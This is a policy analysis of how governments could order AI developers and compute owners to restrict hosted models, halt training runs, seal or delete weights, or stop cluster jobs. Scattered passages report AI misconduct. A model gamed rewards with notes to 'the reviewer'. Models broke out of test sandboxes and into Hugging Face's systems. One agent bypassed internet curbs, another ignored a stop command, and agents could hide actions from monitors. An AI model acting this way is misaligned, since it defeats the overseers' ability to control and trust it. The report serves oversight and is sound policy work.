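No court had settled the question when the controls ended. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in federal court in Washington, asking the court to vacate the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Lutnick lifted the controls a week later without disowning his reading of the law. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew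 that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

Other powers might fit a hosted service better. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the Treasury Department can restrict a service without claiming that a product has crossed a border. But the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as these. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a control defining dangerous models by their technical features. Other developers would then know in advance whether their models were covered.

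### The ways to restrict a hosted model

Lutnick told Anthropic whom to keep out but let the company choose how. An order could instead specify the method, and there are several ways to block access to a hosted service.

A model's host can intervene at any step in handling a request. The service identifies the account that sent the request and checks whether the account has used up its allowance. An automated filter may screen the question. Servers that hold a copy of the weights compute an answer, another filter may screen the answer, and the service sends it to the user.

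| Method | What the host does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Unloads the weights from its servers, or turns the servers off | Nothing, until someone loads the weights again |
| End access | Refuses every outside request for the model | The developer's own use |
| Suspend accounts | Refuses requests from particular users | Everyone else's access |
| Slow the service | Limits how many requests each account can send | Every kind of request, in smaller numbers |
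| Disable one capability | Blocks one type of task | All other tasks |
| Fall back to an earlier model | Sends requests to an older model | Whatever the older model can do |

### Switching the model off

Stopping inference ends all use of the model, so the developer's engineers could not run it to test a repair. Stopping should be quick where one company runs all the servers, because unloading a model is routine. It would take longer if the model ran in several companies' data centres and each had to act. Customers would lose any task under way, such as writing an essay or monitoring a company's network overnight.

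Outsiders would struggle to check that inference had stopped. A request fails in the same way whether the servers are off or rejecting it. An official would have to inspect the data centre or read the server logs, and the company under the order would normally supply those logs.

Ending access to a hosted model blocks outside requests but leaves the servers running. Anthropic described its response as removing access for all users, and it finished in under seven hours. This harmed people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. According to HEAL Security, over 80 people from the security industry, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. Allied governments also lost access, and President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

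This method is the easiest to check because anyone with an account can send a request to the public service and see whether an answer comes back, much as anyone could look for a grounded 737 MAX on a flight-tracking map. But this test would not detect a private connection that the tester does not know about.

### Limiting who can use it, and how much

The host can suspend an account at once if it knows which one. In June the government named a category of people, and Anthropic's records did not show who belonged to it. To check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents, which nobody could have done in an evening. Business customers would also have had to check the nationality of their own staff.

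Lutnick's list of 26 June instead named those who could use Mythos 5 and excluded everyone else. That approach suits a model with a hundred customers far better than one with millions. An order to suspend named accounts does much less harm to other people, but misses anyone who opens a new account or borrows someone else's. Semafor had reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An order to suspend that one partner could have dealt with this concern, but not with the jailbreak, which any user of Fable 5 might have tried.

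A suspended customer can confirm that its own access has ended, but only the host can see the full list of accounts. An official would need the host's records to check the rest. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and an official who asked within that time could see what a suspended account had been doing.

Slowing the service is useful against misuse that depends on volume, such as distillation, which takes a very large number of answers, or searching thousands of programs for flaws. Hosts can already limit use, for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week. A government could order a much lower limit, and the host could apply it within minutes or hours because it already counts requests.

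A limit on requests does not prevent a single dangerous answer. Amazon's researchers had obtained one demonstration of an exploit, and an account restricted to ten questions a day could have obtained it too. A determined user could also spread requests over many accounts. The limit mainly affects businesses that send requests all day, while a person who asks a few questions a week might not notice it. Users can measure their own limit, but they cannot tell whether the host has given a large customer a higher one.

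### Changing what the model will do

Developers disable a capability partly by training the model to decline certain requests and partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block harmful requests or answers. In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour the researchers had described, and says it blocks their technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

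The order lasted eighteen days, but that time included talks with the government and a review of the evidence as well as the training. A host could act faster by making its existing classifiers stricter. Anthropic already sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it had made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more attackers but also blocks more ordinary programmers. The new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

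An order would need to specify which tasks to block, which is difficult in cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. Companies make requests like "Find the flaws in this code" about their own software every day. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A scale like this could give officials a threshold, although the companies that wrote it would also be subject to it.

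Outsiders can try to use a disabled capability to check that it no longer works. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, according to Anthropic, and the company invited independent researchers to report any new jailbreaks. Such tests can show that a known technique no longer works, but not that every other technique would fail. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, nobody could obey an order to make misuse impossible. The classifier also protects only the service, because someone who obtained the weights could run the model without it.

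The last method is to send requests to an earlier model. Anthropic does this for individual requests. When a classifier blocks a question to Fable 5, the service tells the user and passes the question to Opus 4.8. A host could do the same for a whole service very quickly if the older model was still running and there were enough servers for the extra traffic. Customers would keep a working product, though some tasks they had built around the newer model would no longer work properly.

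Falling back to an older model removes only what the newer model does better. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so moving everyone to it would not have stopped the behaviour that led to the order. It would have removed the stronger hacking abilities that officials feared a worse jailbreak might release. Whether that would be enough depends on which of these the order was meant to prevent.

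An outsider can't easily confirm which model is answering, because the host supplies the name on the reply. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that some users thought Fable 5 performed worse within days of its return, but users may not be able to tell whether an apparent change comes from a new model, a stricter filter or their own expectations. An official could learn more by running the same difficult problems before and after the order and comparing the scores.

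### What can keep running

An order that closes a service to the public can still let the developer use the model internally. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the model but placed no limit on its American staff. During the suspension, the company reproduced Amazon's findings and trained the new classifier, which would have been hard without running Fable 5. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed for the same need when it grounded the 737 MAX but let Boeing make test flights.

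But staff inside the company can also misuse a model, and a model can do harm while its developer tests it, as OpenAI's did when it got into Hugging Face's systems. An order could address both problems by stopping all internal use except repair and testing, and by requiring the company to record who ran the model and why. Officials would have to rely heavily on those records, since nobody outside the company sees internal requests. Excluding foreign staff is a poor substitute because many of the people who build these models are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Lutnick had to readmit Anthropic's foreign employees to Mythos 5 two weeks after he excluded them.

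A model may also reach customers through other companies. Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 through its own products and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, all of these routes closed in June because Anthropic disabled the models for every user. When the controls ended, Anthropic had to reopen the routes separately. It reopened its own products on 1 July and promised to restore the cloud services as quickly as possible.

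That worked because Anthropic could get the model switched off on its partners' platforms. Another developer might have given a cloud company the weights to run on its own servers, and kept no technical means of switching the model off. The effect of an order to the developer would then depend on its contract with the cloud company, and the government might have to send the cloud company a second order. If that company and its servers were abroad, another government might have to act. Before drafting an order, officials would need to know which companies run the model, where their servers are, and who can switch each copy off.

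An order that closes every route to a hosted model cannot take back the answers people have already received. If Fable 5 had written a working exploit on 11 June, the user would still have had it on 13 June. Anthropic's 30 days of stored data could have helped investigators identify who had received it and warn the maker of the vulnerable software.

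## What would an order to halt a training run stop, and what happens to the weights?

An order against a hosted model affects something customers already use. The government could act earlier by halting the training run, while the weights are still changing and usually only the developer has them. That would stop the developer from improving the model further in that run, but the developer would keep the model produced so far.

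### Stopping and resuming a run

During a training run, the current weights are held in the chips' working memory, and the software periodically saves a checkpoint to permanent storage. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run contains the weights, a record of recent adjustments to them, which the algorithm uses to calculate the next ones, and the run's position in the training data.

To halt the run, an engineer cancels the job. This clears the chips' memory, and the company loses only the work since the last checkpoint. If the software saves a checkpoint every three hours, a sudden stop erases at most three hours of training. To resume, the engineer loads the last checkpoint, and training continues from there.

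A halted run can resume on different chips in a different place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send that file to another country in about four and a half hours. A full checkpoint is several times larger, but a big company has much faster connections. An order would therefore have to forbid the developer to restart from any checkpoint of the run, on any computers, until the government lifts the order.

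Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rewound and restarted a training run for its own reasons in February 2026. While training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed some of the training tasks and resumed the run.

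The model had picked up the habits during reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training that uses rewards. A model in pre-training only predicts text from stored data, but in RL it may also run code or use other tools, so it can do harm before release. Halting an RL run stops the model from acting as well as from learning.

### Which computation counts as the run?

Pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning happen in sequence, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. A developer can also branch several runs from the same checkpoint.

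An order to halt a model's training could fail if the model's name covers several versions. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would release its Astra model soon, that it had held back some large RL runs for "future versions of Astra", and that it had restarted a large run on 28 August. An order to "halt the training of Astra" might have covered only the version awaiting release, which would have stopped almost nothing, or every later version as well, which would have stopped one of the company's biggest projects.

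Halting training may not delay a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 soon after pausing some of its reinforcement learning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before and spent the few weeks before release going through clearance.

An official could define the run in several ways. An order naming one computing job would be precise, but the developer could cancel that job and start another from the same checkpoint. An order naming a stage, such as reinforcement learning, would leave the developer free to improve the model by other kinds of fine-tuning. A limit on total computation would catch a large pre-training run more easily than the shorter but increasingly important runs that follow it.

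The most workable order would probably define training by its effect. It would list particular weights and forbid any computation that changes them or a copy of them. This would cover every later stage of training and every branch of the run, whatever the developer called it. It would also stop the developer from training the model to behave more safely, so the order would need an exception for repairs. It would not cover distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs and leaves the old weights unchanged.

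Even a good definition of training would leave out other dangerous work, such as the evaluation during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026 without a government order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

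OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products also continued. On 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

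The chips could do other work while the runs were on hold. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. An official who monitored only chip usage might not have noticed the pause.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. For several weeks, the company stopped using higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models. An RL environment is a set-up in which the model attempts a type of task and software scores the result. One run can draw on many environments, so a developer can remove some and continue with the rest. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of a classifier that detects escape attempts.

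OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's account. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would lift the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. It decided never to resume training the model involved.

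This pause covered far more than the one in August and ended sooner. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that RL and internal use resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause on Friday 25 September, so much of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

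These pauses are good evidence that a developer can halt a large run and restart it weeks later, but weaker evidence about how fast it could obey an order. On 20 September the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, according to Exame, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* also mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a stop command and needed manual intervention. An order to stop "immediately" could take hours to carry out unless the developer had rehearsed it.

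### Who could check a pause

Each company chose what to pause, decided when it was safe to resume and supplied nearly all the public information about those decisions. OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI did not announce that the September pause had ended until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, as the Straits Times reported that day in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations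 that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. A review of those incidents would not necessarily establish which RL environments had stopped, or for how long.

Commercial pressure is a reason to want an outside check. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time before moving ahead. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's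 ability to control them. In August, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry.

An official checking whether a run had stopped would start with the software that assigns jobs to chips, which records when each job began and ended. A checkpoint dated after the order would also be strong evidence of a breach, and a missing checkpoint might mean that somebody had deleted it. But the developer holds these records and could alter them, so the official would need to copy them early or get them directly from the cloud company that owns the machines.

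### Keeping, sealing or destroying the weights

A halt leaves the developer holding a set of checkpoints, and an order could deal with them in four main ways.

| Command | What the developer must do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Keep the weights and records unchanged | Run the model, and train a copy of it further |
| Seal | Keep the weights where nobody can load them without permission | Nothing with the model until officials unseal it |
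| Forbid copying | Make no new copies and send none to anyone else | Run the model from the copies it already has |
| Destroy | Delete every copy, backups included | Train a similar model again from the same data and code |

Preserving the weights protects evidence. After its own incidents, Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had realised they were on the real internet, so it reran them with small changes to their surroundings and used research tools to examine their internal workings. Neither would have been possible with logs alone. Investigators can also use earlier checkpoints to look for the point in training at which a behaviour appeared. A preservation order would have to arrive quickly, since developers commonly delete old checkpoints to save storage.

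Preserving the weights does not remove the danger, because the developer could keep using the model internally and a thief could still steal the file. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

Sealing addresses both problems better. The developer could encrypt the file and split the key with an official, so that neither could open it alone. Officials can already seal a suspended pharmacy's drugs for a similar reason. Sealing would hurt a developer more than a pharmacy in one respect, because the developer may be unable to test a repair without the file. Officials could agree to unseal it for supervised tests.

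A server copies the weights into its chips every time it starts running the model. Read literally, a ban on copying would soon shut down any service that uses the model, because its servers could not restart. The order would have to allow these working copies while forbidding new stored copies and transfers.

Destruction is the only one of the four that a government can't undo, so a developer that later won its case could not get its weights back. It also achieves less than it seems to, because the developer keeps its data, code and staff and could train a similar model in a few months. The argument for destruction is strongest when the developer can't prevent a theft. Deleting the weights would then leave nothing to steal, unless the thief has already copied them. In most other emergencies, sealing the weights would give nearly the same protection and keep the evidence, and the government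 could still seek destruction after a hearing.

An order could also make a developer return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February, and seal only the later ones. Anthropic's research gives some evidence that an earlier checkpoint can be safer than a later one. The company trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments, most or all of which the model could cheat, and then put it into simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model from before the extra training did not misbehave to the same degree. However, the company ran the tests itself and made the model worse on purpose.

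Going back to a checkpoint works only if the developer notices the problem in time. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, tended to cheat on its tasks, and the company did not detect this until late in training. Returning to a clean checkpoint at that stage could set the run back far more than three days.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has obtained orders requiring some American companies to delete models in cases about the misuse of personal data.

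In 2021 the FTC finalised a settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos and videos.

In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that they had collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app for children without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

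In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

The FTC checked deletion mainly by requiring each company to send it a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted what the order covered. A false statement would be a crime, and breaking the order could lead to large fines. These penalties give an honest company a strong reason to search thoroughly, and they make a dishonest company worry that a former employee might report it. A sworn statement would not reveal a copy that everyone at the company had forgotten.

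These orders differ from an emergency order in two ways. The companies agreed to them after investigations, so none had to delete a model before having a chance to object. The FTC's complaint was about how the companies had obtained or used personal data, so a leftover copy would have continued the wrong without posing an urgent physical danger. For a model that could attack power stations, a government would reasonably want more than a sworn statement that it had been deleted.

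The agency could first demand a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and files on cloud companies' machines. It could then compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code derived from the file's contents, and search the developer's storage for matches. This search would find only exact copies, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

The FTC's wording is more useful than its method of checking. It required a company to delete models developed "in whole or in part" from the data at issue. An AI order could similarly cover all weights derived in whole or in part from a named training run, including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and perhaps distilled models, without listing each one.

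### What weights are in law

The FTC could order companies to delete models without deciding what kind of thing a model is, because its orders governed what the companies did. By contrast, a court can seize a model as a product only if it counts as a product, and export controls cover it only if it counts as an item.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that created an export classification for the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and complained that it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review recounts.

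The weights may still count as "technology" under the older, general export rules. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard essay says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. These are legal commentators' views, and no court has confirmed them. Even if they are right, export law controls transfers, so it is a poor basis for ordering an American company to delete weights it keeps in the United States.

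An English court has come closer to deciding what weights are. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency Getty sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom and dropped that part of its complaint. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the country by offering the model for download. English copyright law defines an infringing copy as a kind of "article", so the High Court had to decide whether a file could be an article.

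Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article could be intangible, so something stored electronically could qualify. But she rejected Getty's claim because the weights did not contain or reproduce the photographs, although training on the photographs had changed the weights.

The judgment only slightly helps a government that wants to treat weights as a thing. It concerns one British copyright statute, and higher courts could disagree. American product-safety law also defines a consumer product as an "article", but an American court could decide that Congress meant only physical goods such as heaters and toys. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue a dangerous product directly, and anyone who tried to sue a set of weights that way would first have to convince the court that weights are an article.

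A government can avoid much of the uncertainty by addressing its order to the developer. An order to stop a computation, seal a file or hand over half of an encryption key still needs statutory authority, but no court has to decide first whether the file is a product, a technology or a kind of speech.

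## Can an order act on the computers instead of the model?

An order to a developer works only if the developer is able and willing to stop its own work. OpenAI's failed automatic stop in September 2026 showed that even a willing developer can be slow. A government could instead order the company that owns the computers to end the job, which that company could do without the developer's help.

### How far a cluster resembles a factory

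A cluster is more like a factory than any other possible AI target, because it has an address, an owner and a power supply. The largest sites are easy to locate. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2, one of Elon Musk's data centres, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

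These estimates come from satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes the size of the cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's real figure could therefore be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three could be wrong, but this matters little to an official who only needs to find the building.

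Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites it tracks held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The researchers looked for the largest sites first, so they have probably missed few of those, but most of the world's AI chips are at sites they don't track.

Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The US government alone could therefore give orders to the owners of most of it. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent.

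OpenAI and Anthropic, however, get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. An order to remove Anthropic from that site would go to a competitor.

Officials could also have the site's electricity cut off, which would stop every job there, including those of unrelated customers. Power use can show from outside that a site is busy, but not what it is doing. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

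The main difference between a cluster and a factory is that a cluster isn't tied to one product. Sunland's plant made peanut butter, so stopping sales from the plant stopped sales of that peanut butter. A cluster may train one model and run another on the same day, and a developer can train the same model on any large enough group of chips. When officials close a factory, its unsold stock also stays in the warehouse, but by the time they close a cluster, the developer may have copied the weights to another site.

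The FDA could suspend Sunland's registration, but no American agency registers data centres for training AI models. The government would therefore need a separate power to give orders to a data centre's owner.

### Ordering the owner to stop a job

An owner ordered to stop a particular training run must identify which job on its computers to stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined how much cloud companies could tell about their customers' work, drawing partly on six interviews with such companies. It proposed that they act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments.

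A cloud company always has billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and which the customer can't easily falsify. The company also monitors power consumption and network traffic between machines to keep its equipment working, and some companies record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies normally cannot read a customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it.

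This information is often enough to recognise a large pre-training run. Heim and colleagues expected such a run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication patterns among them and little traffic to the internet. Inference for a popular service should look different, because the servers exchange data with users all day and the load rises and falls with demand.

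The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Researchers trained a classifier on records from more than 3,000 AI-chip jobs at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computing centre, and it could sort AI jobs among ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. Separating training from inference is a related but different task. Researchers in this field also mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware arrangements, so real customers' work would be more varied.

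Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, and ten of them are training runs that an order forbids. A classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 50 lawful jobs. If the company stopped every flagged job, about five in six of the jobs it stopped would be lawful. To avoid this, it would have to investigate each one first, which takes time in an emergency.

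Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a service, because the chips alternate between inference and training and the model may use tools that reach the internet. An owner who identifies training by its steady computation and light outside traffic could easily mistake such a run for an ordinary service.

A customer can also disguise its work, though this would probably slow it down. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. The strongest check is to calculate the most a customer could have computed from the number of chips it rented and how long it had them. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieved 34 per cent of their top speed. A customer who rented 2,000 of the chips for a month cannot have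 done it. Billing records are therefore much more reliable for ruling a customer out than for proving what it did.

An order to cut off a named tenant would be easier for the computers' owner to obey than an order to stop "the training run", because the owner would not have to interpret the tenant's work. The order should also cover the tenant's stored checkpoints, so that the tenant cannot resume training elsewhere. The owner can freeze storage without being able to read it.

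### Ordering a cloud company to refuse a customer

An order could also forbid a cloud company from serving a named customer at any of its sites. The company would need to recognise that customer if they returned under another name.

Cloud companies collect names, payment details, internet addresses and sometimes identity documents, but a determined customer can fake many of these. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies adopt the checks banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns a company. This would be affordable because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

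The cloud company cannot tell at this stage whether the customer wants the chips for training or inference, since the work has not begun. It can ask, and it can judge from the size of the request. A request for tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network suggests training.

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US government was starting to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The requirements came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's administration returned to the subject with the November rule on remote use of chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which applies to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

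Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, put the limit at about 750 H100 chips. At the speed in the earlier example, 750 chips would need about 20 years to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

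The limit depends on how much computing power the customer can use, so applying it doesn't require distinguishing training from inference. But the rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site displays, and covers customers who train or supply models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. To apply these provisions, the data centre has to know what the chips are for. If the data centre will not provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

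Data centres that already served restricted companies had 90 days to get a licence, which is too slow for an emergency. The department can act faster by informing one party that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of this use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This notice resembles the "is informed" letter to Anthropic but applies to chips. Such a notice would not help against an American developer training a dangerous model for American customers, because the rule concerns only restricted countries.

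A data centre that received such a letter could question the department's authority, as lawyers did over the letter to Anthropic. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. BIS now says its rules have forbidden renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which was still a bill when the rule took effect.

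### Controls built into the chips

A government could also require chips to transmit their location, or to run only with permission. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, takes the milder approach. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, in early December 2026, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill.

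One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The reply must carry a signature that only that chip can produce, or a smuggler could have another computer answer for it.

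The method gives only a rough location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described it as precise enough to identify the country and reported that Google already uses something similar to track its own chips.

The chip industry publicly questioned whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing in writing supports his account, and Nvidia did not comment. However, Nvidia's later actions support it. Eastland reports that the company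 announced it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track the location of their processors.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) pointed out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. That version let the department rely on periodic inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrived, and it gave the department a year to set the requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection to predictable inspections is sound. The bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to a cluster in Texas.

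Locating a chip does not stop it from computing. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but Eastland's account of the bill mentions only tracking and inventory checks. Such a lock could be a powerful emergency control, since officials could stop a cluster without sending anyone to the site. But a chip that was already running might continue until somebody restarted it, and the lock would stop every customer's work on the chip. Anyone who stole the means of granting or refusing permission could also shut down a large share of a country's computing.

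The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Addressee | What the addressee can see | Can it tell training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a job or cut off a tenant | The cluster's owner | Chips rented, power, network traffic and sometimes how busy each chip is | Often, for a large pre-training run; less reliably for reinforcement learning |
| Refuse a named customer | A cloud company | Identity, payment details and the size of the request | Only by asking, or guessing from the size of the request |
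| Location check or start-up lock | The chip maker, or whoever exports or owns the chips | The chip's rough location, and possibly its temperature and power use | Not from location; power readings might give a clue |

### Other customers, other countries

A hospital may analyse scans and a bank may check payments for fraud on the same cluster where a developer trains a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It also notes that Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers. Closing a whole site could therefore do more harm to bystanders than to the developer. An order against one tenant avoids most of this harm if the owner can separate that tenant's machines from the others.

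The tenant could then take its work to another country. When Chinese companies began renting American chips abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review. Moving a large run during an emergency would be harder, because the developer would have to find tens of thousands of connected chips that nobody else was using. A developer that expected an order could reserve the chips in advance.

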